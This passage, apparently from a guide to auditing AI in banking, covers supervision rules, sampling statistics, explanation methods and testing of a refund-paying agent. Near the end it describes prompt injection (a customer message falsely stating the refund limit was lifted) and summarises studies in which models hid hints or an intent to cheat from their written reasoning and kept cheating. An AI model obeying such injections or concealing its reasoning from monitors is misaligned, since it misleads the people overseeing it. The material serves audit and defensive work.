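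Human overrides are harder to interpret. Suppose lending staff reviewed 2,000 borderline applications and departed from the model's recommendation in six. The model may be very good, or the staff may approve whatever it recommends. Dupont and colleagues write that an employee who contradicts the algorithm may become liable for the result, so following it can feel safer even when it is wrong. To find out which explanation is right, the auditor can put a few invented applications with obvious errors, such as an income with an extra zero, through the normal queue. If reviewers miss most of the errors, their review gives little protection.

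Some officials doubt this kind of control more generally. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important than this. An auditor can test accountability too, by asking which senior manager is responsible for the loan model's decisions and what that person has done in the past year to check them.

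The auditor reviews complaints last, though they can reveal faults that the other steps miss. A complaint may be the bank's only sign that it turned down a reliable applicant. A dozen complaints from employees of one company could show that the system misreads that company's payslips, a data fault that no ranking test would have found. The auditor also compares the reasons given to customers with the reasons the system produced. Dupont and colleagues recommend that firms not let staff define or reword an algorithm's explanations, because an edited explanation can conceal what drove the decision.

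### When repeating a test is justified

In re-performance, auditors repeat a validator's test with the same data and method to check whether they get the same result. But an auditor who designs a new test of the model has started to validate it.

Re-performance seems justified when an important decision depends on a single number, when the file contains contradictions, or when the validator's independence is in doubt. It also helps if the test is quick. Counting defaults among 10,000 loans takes perhaps a day. If the auditor counts 360 defaults and the validator reported 310, the validator may have counted loans 90 days overdue when the bank's policy defines default as 60 days. If so, the auditor has found a fault in the validation without giving any opinion on the boosted trees.

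Building a competing model would rarely be worth the effort. Dupont and colleagues write that a bank's credit model typically takes tens of employees several years to build, even when it uses only the bank's own data. The auditor can use the validator's simpler benchmark instead, although any fault in it could then affect her findings.

Damen and colleagues let an auditor add an explanation method to a system herself if the firm has no second line to challenge its models, which they think is more likely outside finance. She then takes on the roles of both second and third line. If a second line exists, they expect her to send the problem back to it. The exception is reasonable because the firm would otherwise have no check at all. If she later audits that model, the IIA's standard on disclosing impairments to objectivity would seem to apply. The firm could instead have an outsider do the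 next audit.

### How much a sample of files can show

With 400 models, the auditor will read only some of the validation files in depth. If a share p of all validations is deficient and she draws n files at random, the chance that she draws at least one deficient file is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10 percent of validations are deficient and an auditor draws 25 files at random, the chance that all 25 are sound is 0.9^25, or about 7 percent. The chance of drawing at least one deficient file is about 93 percent. If only 2 percent of validations are deficient, that chance falls to about 40 percent.

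| Share of validations that are deficient | 25 files | 60 files | 150 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 40% | 70% | 95% |

The formula treats each draw as independent, but the auditor will not draw the same file twice, so the true chances are slightly higher. With 400 files, they rise only from 40 percent to 41 percent.

If an auditor finds no deficient validation files in a sample of 25, she can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a deficiency rate above about 11 percent. A bank with 400 models could still have more than forty deficient validations.

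The calculation also assumes that she recognises a deficient file when she reads it. If she spots only half of them, a true rate of 10 percent looks to her like 5 percent, and her chance of finding at least one in 25 files drops from 93 to 72 percent. Reading more files would help somewhat, but if she can't recognise a certain kind of fault at all, for example because she doesn't understand how boosted trees can exploit leaked data, she won't find it however many files she reads.

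A random draw of 25 models from 400 also has only a one-in-sixteen chance of including the personal-loan model, which is the most important one. Auditors would do better to examine every model with a high materiality rating and sample randomly from the rest. The random sample then supports an estimate for the lower-rated models, and the high-rated models need no estimate because the auditors have examined them all.

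### EU AI Act duties as audit criteria

The EU's AI Act also gives auditors legal requirements to check against. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which imposes duties on the firms that make and use them. The EU postponed these duties in 2026, and they now take effect in December 2027. Until then, an auditor can report that a bank is unprepared for these rules but not that it has broken them.

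The duties depend on the bank's role. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both. A bank that buys the model from a vendor is normally only a deployer. Most of the development duties then fall on the vendor, and the bank's auditor would check whether the bank obtained the vendor's documentation and follows it.

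Four of the duties translate fairly directly into audit tests:

| Duty | What the auditor can ask | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Could a new validator learn the model's purpose, training data and limits from the file? | The technical file, compared with the version in use |
| Logging | Can the bank trace a past decision to its inputs and model version? | Logs for a sample of refusals |
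| Transparency | Do lending staff have the information to interpret an estimate correctly? | The provider's instructions; interviews with staff |
| Human oversight | Can named people understand, overrule and stop the system, and do they? | Written authority, training records, override data |

According to Damen and colleagues, deployers of high-risk systems also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and a refused applicant has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They add that the Act does not require internal audit, so auditors check whether the firm meets these duties because the board wants assurance. They also note that no provision specifies how a firm should maintain fairness, so the auditor has to derive a criterion from the requirements on data, oversight and transparency.

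The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions made solely by automated means and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. An auditor can test the bank's explanations against that requirement before December 2027.

In their article, Damen and colleagues ask whether adding an explanation method to an opaque model helps a firm comply, and how auditors could use such a method themselves. Their answer is "it depends". They recommend that auditors start with the firm's AI policies, then review the system's documentation and the quality of its explanations. Auditors then check whether human reviewers have the tools, authority and expertise to intervene, and examine the logs of decisions, interventions and model changes. Damen and colleagues consider it a design deficiency if a high-risk system has no means of explanation at all. If the deficiency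 is serious enough to block the system's use, they see no point in testing how well the control operates.

The article illustrates the methods with a model fitted to a public set of German loans, which correctly predicts 74 percent of 200 test cases. The model gives one applicant an 82 percent chance of a bad loan, and the explanation lists a low checking-account balance and young age as the main drivers. An auditor should question the role of age, because the bank would have to justify treating young applicants worse. The article also notes that deleting the column for sex does not make the model fair, since other inputs can serve as proxies for it.

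Damen and colleagues do not point out that the model in their example adds little accuracy over approving every loan. Their table lists 165 good loans and 35 bad ones, so approving them all would have been right 82.5 percent of the time. (About 30 percent of loans in the full dataset are bad, so the table may have predictions and outcomes swapped. Approving every loan would then be right 70.5 percent of the time, which is still close to the model's accuracy.) Overall accuracy is a crude measure here because a default usually costs a bank more than a lost customer. Even so, an auditor who looked only at the explanation charts would not learn how little the model adds, which supports the article's advice to assess explanations together with performance.

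Part of the paper's legal argument seems too strong. Damen and colleagues infer that every AI system covered by the Act needs explanations because anyone may complain to an authority about any such system. But a right to complain does not by itself oblige the firm to explain, and the Act's specific right to an explanation applies to decisions made with certain high-risk systems. They also expect that auditors would need outside experts to add an explanation method to a system. This is plausible, though their own firm could supply those experts.

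### The French proposal for a more technical audit

The 2020 ACPR document by Dupont and colleagues proposes more technical work for internal auditors than the American agencies do. Auditors would combine an analytical approach, in which they examine the source code, data and documentation, with an empirical one, in which they treat the model as a black box and observe how it responds. For the empirical part, they would use explanation methods, test datasets they have assembled themselves, and challenger models, which are competing models built for comparison.

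The depth of the analysis depends on which of four levels of explanation the system needs. Observation covers what the algorithm is for and how its output varies with its input. Justification gives reasons for a result. Approximation shows roughly how the model works, using explanation methods and a study of its structure. Replication aims to prove that the algorithm works correctly, which requires reviewing the code line by line and examining all the data and parameters.

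Dupont and colleagues suggest a level for each reader in several uses:

| Reader | Use | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Compensation offer on an insurance claim | Observation |
| Customer | Online quote for home insurance | Justification |
| Staff who monitor the process | Insurance claims; freezing of suspect assets | Justification |
| Board and senior management | Approval of a solvency model | Justification |
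| Auditor | Insurance claims and quotes; freezing of suspect assets | Approximation |
| Validation team | Solvency model | Replication |

The table has validators examining a model more deeply than auditors, which matches the usual boundary between the two roles. The levels also reflect how much is at stake, however, and the only row for validators concerns the model that determines how much capital an insurer or bank needs. The table gives no auditor's level for that model and has no row for deciding who gets a loan, so it doesn't show that approximation is always enough for an auditor.

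The most useful part of the proposal may be its first step for systems with a low level of explanation. Before any testing, the auditor checks whether that level suits the risks and legal requirements of the process. A bank that only observes how its loan model behaves, because the vendor will disclose nothing more, would fail this check.

The French and American positions differ less in practice than their wording suggests. A test dataset of 500 invented loan applications is small enough to count as a check on the validator's work, while a full challenger model would clearly duplicate it. Dupont and colleagues admit that challenger models take a lot of time and money, and they were writing partly for supervisors, who also want ways to test models from outside. Their document presents ideas for consultation, based on workshops with a few volunteer firms. It shows what a supervisor's technical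 staff thought feasible in 2020 but does not require auditors to work this way.

### Should supervisors rely on internal auditors?

When American examiners find a significant weakness at a bank, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix it. In an October 2025 statement, the Federal Reserve told examiners to accept internal audit's confirmation that the fix worked, and not to repeat its checks, whenever they had rated the audit function satisfactory. Roland (2025), in *US Fed supervisors told to defer to bank's own enforcement audits*, called the statement bank-friendly.

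*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced the earlier statement in April 2026. Examiners now have to assess internal audit's confirmation of the particular repair and rely on it if it is satisfactory. They may do their own checks if the audit function is ineffective or absent, or if auditors have not confirmed the repair. The new wording is somewhat stricter because a good overall rating is no longer enough.

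The main argument for relying on auditors is that it avoids duplicated work. If an auditor spends twenty days confirming that a bank has repaired its loan model, an examiner who repeats the same tests uses time that could go to an unexamined risk. Supervisors already took the effectiveness of internal audit into account when deciding how far to rely on its work, under the Federal Reserve's *Supplemental Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing*. Banks also gain a reason to look for their own faults, because Guynn and Williams tell examiners that a weakness the bank finds itself and promptly starts to repair should usually be treated as a non-binding observation. A commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), concludes that the principles favour banks on balance, but also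 describes them as rewarding repair.

Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reports an opposing worry among risk managers that the US is substituting auditors for supervisors and could compromise the auditors' independence. Management wants the examiners' demand closed, and the auditor's signature now counts heavily towards closing it. The auditor reports to the audit committee, which gives her some protection, but the bank still employs her. Previously, an auditor who signed too readily risked an examiner repeating the test and getting a different result. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars, in *FRB's New Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025), describes the change for auditors as a shift from "oversight to reliance" and expects tension when auditors and supervisors reach different conclusions.

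Under the April memo, examiners also may no longer delay closing a matter to test whether a repair lasts, and should issue a new demand if the repair fails. For the personal-loan model, they could close the matter many months before anyone can compare the recalibrated estimates with repayments. Guynn and Williams also stop most horizontal reviews of the largest banks, in which examiners compare one practice across several banks. These comparisons are one of the better ways to notice that a bank's auditors are lenient.

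The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors analysed 97 enforcement cases brought by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. City AM's *'Wake-up call' for UK financial firms* reports that many of the firms had ignored warnings from their own auditors and that thirteen had no internal audit at all. The auditors' work was evidently informative where it existed, but their warnings did not get the faults fixed. The institute wants regulators to challenge firms directly when audit coverage is weak. It represents internal auditors, so it has an interest in a stronger role for them, and the cases include only firms that the regulator penalised.

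A broader version of the dispute has also reached Congress. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing growing risks from AI, urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. Under the April memo, examiners can issue a demand based on a bank's safety and soundness only if its finances have suffered significant harm or there is a significant probability that they will. A loan model that wrongly refuses a few thousand people would rarely meet that test, so examiners might never issue a demand for which they could then rely on auditors' work.

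For the demands that remain, examiners have the strongest grounds for relying on the auditor when she has repeated at least one important test. If she has only read the validator's report and the examiner has only read hers, three people have approved the repair but only the validator has tested it. Examiners can check the audit file to see whether she repeated a test. The Federal Reserve could also compare how often it has to issue a second demand for the same fault at banks whose auditors repeated tests and at banks whose auditors did not.

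## How the checks change for generative and agentic systems

The personal-loan model turns an application into a number, and it gives the same application the same number until somebody refits it. Generative AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produces text instead. An agentic system, or agent, chooses and carries out actions, such as making a payment, with limited human approval. Most agents today are language models connected to tools, which are other software the model can operate.

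Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle disputed card payments. A customer writes that a shop charged her twice. The agent reads her message, looks up the account, checks the case against the bank's refund policy, and either pays a refund or passes the case to staff. The bank lets it pay up to 200 dollars without approval, but no more than that, and only into the customer's own account.

### Why one validation does not last

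A language model generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next word and picking one, usually at random. A different word early on can lead to a different conclusion, so an agent built on the model may grant one refund request and refuse an identical one. Running each case once therefore doesn't show a validator how often the agent would make the same decision.

This spoils the monthly check on vendor models with invented applicants. The agent's answers will differ even if the vendor has changed nothing, so the validator has to run each case many times and compare rates. Say the agent passes a suspicious claim to staff in 90 of 100 runs in May and in 80 of 100 in June. The standard error of the difference is

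√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.05

The drop of 10 percentage points is two standard errors, which suggests a change but does not prove one. With only 20 runs a month, the same drop would be less than one standard error.

Real changes can have several causes. If the bank rents its language model, the provider may update or replace it. The bank's own staff can change the agent's behaviour by rewording the prompt (the standing instructions that describe its task) or by connecting another tool. An agent that could only read accounts in March might therefore be able to close them in April without any change to the model.

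The validator also has to judge a chain of actions rather than a single output. In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls for tests of entire workflows because agents can take several steps without a human. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99.5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole chain correctly only about 95 percent of the time. A validator who tested the steps only separately would miss that about one case in twenty goes wrong.

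Checking each step an agent takes won't reveal every fault. IMDA points out that an agent can follow the prescribed steps, stay within its authority and still treat a group unfairly. The refund agent might approve claims from fluent writers more often than the same claims from customers who struggle with English. To detect this, the validator would have to submit the same complaint in different wordings and compare the refund rates.

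### What the April guidance left out

The American agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, their April 2026 guidance on model risk. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary of the later OCC text, notes that the agencies still expected banks to draw on their existing risk management when setting controls for these systems. The American Banker article on the guidance concludes that a bank may choose its own way of testing agents but must answer an examiner's questions about it.

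The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, which would let them collect views before writing anything more specific. Steptoe's mid-November account of the regulatory background lists the April guidance and a September framework for state bank examiners but no such request, so it had probably not been issued by then.

The exclusion leaves a gap when an agent uses a model that the guidance covers. Suppose an agent collects an applicant's details, runs the personal-loan model and writes the offer. SR 26-2 covers the loan model but not the agent. If the agent enters a monthly income where the model expects an annual one, the model works as validated but the applicant still gets the wrong answer. A validation team that follows the scope of the guidance literally could test the loan model thoroughly and never check the data the agent enters into it.

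### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC then acted without the other two agencies. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework that helps examiners assess banks' use of AI. "Super Intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence and includes ordinary systems. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the bulletin covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. It therefore does not cover state-chartered banks supervised by the Federal Reserve.

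In a footnote, the OCC states that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is "more applicable" to those that are. The framework partly covers the systems that the April principles leave out, but it has less force. The law firms agree that it creates no new requirements, and Steptoe adds that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), departing from the framework is not enough to justify a matter requiring attention, which is a formal demand that a bank fix a problem. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly, and discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI and human review.

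The OCC's main principle is that controls can grow stronger as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The OCC says only that their intensity "could increase", so Jones Day overstates the point when it writes that the OCC "instructs" controls to be proportional. Risk may depend on the consequences, how much agency the bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, rather than on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. In April, by contrast, the agencies removed fixed rules from the definition of a model and treated complexity as a source of risk.

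Steptoe lists seven factors that examiners may use to place a system in one of four tiers. They can be applied to the refund agent in two versions, one that recommends refunds and one that pays them:

| Factor | Recommends refunds to staff | Pays refunds itself |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | An employee may be misled | Money leaves the bank |
| Reversibility | The employee can reject the advice | The bank has to recover the money |
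| Customer or financial impact | Mostly delay, if staff check properly | Direct losses or wrongful refusals |
| Autonomy | A person approves each refund | Nobody approves refunds up to 200 dollars |
| Data sensitivity | Account records | The same |
| Explainability | Limited | The same |
| Provenance | A provider's language model | The same |

Both columns describe the same technology. In Jones Day's summary, Tier 4 is the lowest and covers systems under human control with no exposed customer or financial data. Even the version that only recommends would rank above that, because it reads account records. Tier 1 covers systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances, so the version that makes payments could well belong there. The OCC gives no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues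 AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Two examiners could therefore reasonably put the same agent in different tiers.

One of the framework's sixteen components extends model risk management to these systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC says that some of the usual principles may be instructive, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to the consequences, the rate of change and the variability of outputs. Steptoe reads the OCC as recognising that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient. Much of what the agencies excluded in April therefore returns in November as suggestions to examiners.

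Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may document an agent before deployment and again after a material change. The record would cover what the agent is and isn't designed to do, who may start it, which data and systems it can access, what actions it can take, and when a human should review or suspend it. An auditor can then compare the agent's behaviour with this record. Crowell & Moring similarly say that purpose statements and activity records may be needed to tell whether an agent stayed within its authority.

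The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. Steptoe warns that naming a reviewer may not amount to meaningful oversight, because the person needs the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. If the refund agent handled 100,000 cases a year and a reviewer spent two minutes on each, approval would take about 3,300 hours, the work of roughly two full-time employees. One person with other duties could not properly review every case.

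The OCC groups "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" with testing, documentation and vendor risk under assurance, which is meant to provide evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". Even a good validation report from before launch is therefore not enough for auditors. But the framework covers documentation and internal audit in less than two pages, so auditors will have to work out most of the tests themselves.

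### Singapore and the United Kingdom

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, has gone further in stating what it expects of firms, though less far on agents. It consulted on guidelines for AI risk management in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Firms have until October 2027 to meet the first part and October 2028 to meet the rest.

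The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) describes the first part as governance, an inventory of AI uses and the ability to assess their risks, followed by testing, monitoring and human control. A risk assessment has to consider how autonomous a system is. Basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as with proofreading emails. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) also holds firms accountable for AI that a third party built or runs. A firm that can't bring the risk within its appetite should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

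None of this explains how a validator should test an agent, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. An industry white paper developed under a MAS initiative is more relevant. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* says the white paper sets out how a firm authorises an agent's actions, what triggers human oversight, and what the system records at each decision. The white paper is an industry proposal, and firms don't have to follow it.

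In October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples come from its supervision and from firms' tests, and they are illustrations rather than rules. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), some firms had added governance only after deployment or had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. The FCA holds that agentic systems require "continuous, conditional assurance". Firms could apply this by making an approval lapse when a stated condition fails, for example when the provider replaces the model.

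The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 23 November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises it as requiring firms to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks they create, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. The FCA also asks firms to prepare for customers' own agents and to consider whether to accept payments those agents instruct. A bank's auditor can inspect the bank's own refund agent, but has no access to a customer's agent and can only check how the bank established who had authorised it.

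British officials are not sure that the existing rules are enough. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Pinsent Masons. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that several participants at industry roundtables called SS1/23, the British statement on model risk, a practical help in adopting AI, but that there were also doubts that current model risk methods could be sustained as autonomous systems spread.

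For now, agents as independent as the refund agent seem rare. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the firms that answered a 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy, and that fewer than 10 percent expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned systems. Banks therefore have some time to work out how to test such agents.

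### What 300 clean test runs prove

Suppose the validators give the refund agent 300 independent test cases, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in use, and it makes no forbidden payment. As with a sample of validation files, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

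Even if all 300 test runs are clean, the results are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 percent, or about 1,000 forbidden payments in 100,000 actions. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 runs can't establish that. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate highest failure rate still compatible with the test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Errors in 100,000 actions | Clean runs needed |
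|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 30,000 |

Software can run 30,000 cases and check each payment against the limit and the account number. Checking whether each refund was justified is much harder because somebody has to read every case, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are 30 cases repeated ten times, and the agent nearly always handles a given case the same way, the test provides little more information than 30 runs would, and the bound rises to almost 10 percent. The validator can repeat cases to measure how much the agent varies, but needs different cases to find out where it fails.

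Fraudsters are a further problem because they don't choose their cases at random. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that the agent reads, such as a customer message stating that the bank has lifted the refund limit. If one wording works, the fraudster will keep using it, so the failure rate in use could be many times the rate in the test. Validators can have colleagues attack the agent, but even if those attacks fail, others could still succeed.

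Finally, the validators have to repeat at least part of the test after any change of model, prompt or tools.

### Permissions, logs and monitoring as audit evidence

Since tests before launch leave so much uncertain, an auditor has to give more weight to the controls that limit the agent and the records of its actions. She might first ask where the 200-dollar limit is enforced. If it's only written in the prompt, the language model will usually stay within it, but the 300 runs didn't establish how often it won't. If the payment system rejects any larger amount, the limit holds whatever the model writes.

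A fixed rule of that kind is also much easier to test. The auditor can try a payment of 200.01 dollars, a payment to a stranger's account, and two payments of 150 dollars for the same complaint. If both 150-dollar payments go through, the agent can exceed the limit by splitting a refund. She can also time how long staff take to stop the agent. If it handles 400 cases an hour and they need half an hour, it will process another 200 cases before it stops.

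Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its decisions right. If the agent can refund at most 200 dollars per case, 1,000 mistaken refunds cost the bank at most 200,000 dollars. Wrongful refusals involve no payment, so payment rules can't be used to detect them. To find them, the bank has to review a sample of refused claims and follow up complaints.

The logs need to show the model and prompt versions, the material the agent read, every use of a tool, and any human approval. They should come from the systems that carried out the actions, because an agent's own summary of its work may be wrong. A random sample can easily miss rare breaches, but software can check all 100,000 payments against the rules. The auditor should therefore sample only for questions that need judgement.

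Blocked attempts are particularly informative. Suppose the payment system rejected 40 forbidden payments in the agent's first 10,000 cases. The bank lost no money, but the auditor now knows that the agent attempts forbidden payments in roughly 0.4 percent of cases and that the bank relies entirely on the block to stop them. The FCA has said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, and a count like this would help a firm recognise them.

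Ordinary technical monitoring may miss such problems because it mainly shows whether a system is running. Steptoe notes the risk that an agent keeps running while taking unauthorised actions. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC wants monitoring to address both average performance and rare events that could do material harm. An auditor would learn very little about forbidden payments or the customers who gave up from a dashboard showing that the agent resolves 97 percent of cases without a complaint.

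### Whether a model's stated reasons count as evidence

A language model can also write out its reasons, either before it acts or when somebody asks afterwards. The refund agent's file might read, "The shop charged the card twice within a minute, so I approved the refund." This looks like a careful employee's note and is far easier to read than a chart of feature attributions. But the model produces the note the same way it produces any other text, so the note may not describe what led to the decision.

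Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

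*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of a model's internal calculations, found a similar mismatch in simple arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. The answer was right, and an auditor would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

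Reading the reasons can still be useful because they sometimes reveal misconduct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, used one language model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers penalised the model during training for reasoning that showed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. Similarly, if a bank rewards its agent for writing reasons that sound compliant, the reasons may sound better while the decisions stay the same.

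All these experiments used models from early 2025 or before, mostly on tasks far from banking, so validators shouldn't apply the percentages to a current refund agent. But a validator can run the same kind of test on that agent. She takes 200 disputed claims and makes two copies of each, identical except that one describes the customer as a premium account holder. If the agent refunds 120 claims with that label and 80 without it, and its written reasons hardly ever mention the account type, then the reasons omit a factor that affects its decisions. The bank's policy may permit better treatment for premium customers, but the recorded reasons would still be misleading about why they got it.

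An auditor can therefore use an agent's stated reasons as leads. If the agent writes that the shop charged the card twice within a minute, the auditor can look for both charges in the card records and use those records as the evidence. A reason that openly describes a breach of policy deserves immediate investigation, but an innocent-sounding reason deserves much less weight because it can accompany a faulty decision as easily as a sound one.

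## What makes an explanation reliable: definitions and limits

The refund agent's written reasons may have little to do with how it reached a decision. Explanations of the personal-loan model have a firmer basis, because software calculates them from the model's outputs. But a correctly calculated explanation can still describe something other than what the validator wanted to know, or change when someone repeats the calculation.

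A reviewer who calls an explanation reliable could mean several things. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, proposed a standard checklist for explanation methods because researchers had not agreed on which properties to assess. They warn that software can lose a property that the method has in theory, so a validator should test the bank's own installation. Seven properties are relevant to the loan model:

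| Property | Meaning | Possible measure | What goes wrong in a review without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation matches what the model computes | Share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation reproduces | The validator approves a description of some other model |
| Stability | A small change in the case, data sample or seed changes the explanation little | Change in the explanation divided by change in the inputs | Near-identical applicants get different reasons, and the validator can't tell which to investigate |
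| Reproducibility | The same model, case and settings give the same explanation | Share of pairs of reruns that disagree | The auditor cannot confirm the explanation on file |
| Consistency between methods | Different methods give similar accounts | Overlap between their lists of main inputs | The developer can choose the method with the most convenient answer |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the gap between this output and the average | Size of any remainder | Part of the estimate has no explanation |
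| Comprehensibility | The intended reader understands the explanation and acts on it correctly | Share of readers who correctly predict what the model will do | The reader approves a chart that she has misread |
| Actionability | Following the explanation changes the output as promised | Change in the output when the input rises or falls | The customer makes an effort that does not help |

### Measuring the properties

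Fidelity is easiest to measure when the explanation makes predictions of its own. A developer might fit one small decision tree to the outputs of the boosted trees and present it as a summary of them. If f is the model's estimate for an applicant, g is the small tree's estimate and f̄ is the model's average estimate, a common measure is

1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

with both sums taken over a set of test applicants. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the small tree does no better than giving everybody the average. Some developers report the share of decisions on which the two agree, which can flatter the summary. If the bank refuses 5 percent of applicants, a small tree that approves everyone agrees with the model 95 percent of the time. The validator should ask for the rate of agreement among refused applicants, which in this case is zero.

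A feature attribution makes no predictions, so this score does not apply to it. There is no generally accepted substitute either, according to Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that works with financial supervisors. But a validator can easily check completeness. If φ₁ to φ_d are the shares of the d inputs, then

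φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average of f over the reference group

If the feature contributions don't add up to the expected total, that suggests a mistake, such as running the explanation on an old version of the model. A correct total is much weaker evidence that the explanation is right, because moving 0.05 from income to missed payments would leave the total unchanged.

For reproducibility and for consistency between methods, the validator compares lists. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use several measures, including the Jaccard distance:

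1 − (number of inputs on both lists) / (number of inputs on either list)

If two runs agree on two of their top three inputs, the Jaccard distance between the lists is 0.5, because two of the four different inputs appear in only one list. This measure ignores order, which matters if the bank's letter to a refused applicant names a main reason. Rank-biased overlap compares the first entries, then the first two, and so on, and gives the early entries more weight. For a model with only three inputs, swapping the top two produces a distance of 0.33 in the version that Hwang and colleagues use, and swapping the bottom two produces 0.11. The Jaccard distance is zero in both cases.

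Measures based on the size of the shares can hide the same problem. If income gets 0.051 and missed payments 0.049 in one run, and the reverse in the next, the shares have hardly changed but the main reason has. A bank could therefore set a limit on how often pairs of reruns have different top inputs. If missed payments ranks first in four of five reruns and income ranks first in the other, the top input differs in four of the ten pairs.

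Stability can conflict with fidelity. If the boosted trees' estimates jump at an income threshold, a faithful explanation has to change there too. The validator should check whether the model's estimates jump before treating an unstable explanation as unreliable.

Comprehensibility can also conflict with fidelity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a readable chart for a model with 300 inputs has to leave most of them out. If an applicant's risk is 20 points above average and the four largest inputs account for 14 of those points, a chart of those four omits the other 6.

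Actionability is easier to test, because the bank can change the input and run the model again. But a change that lowers the estimated risk may not make the borrower more likely to repay. Closing an unused credit card, for example, might move an applicant below the cut-off without affecting her ability to repay. Sokol and Flach therefore want developers to tell readers when an explanation is actionable but not causal.

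### The Shapley formula and the choice of reference group

The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

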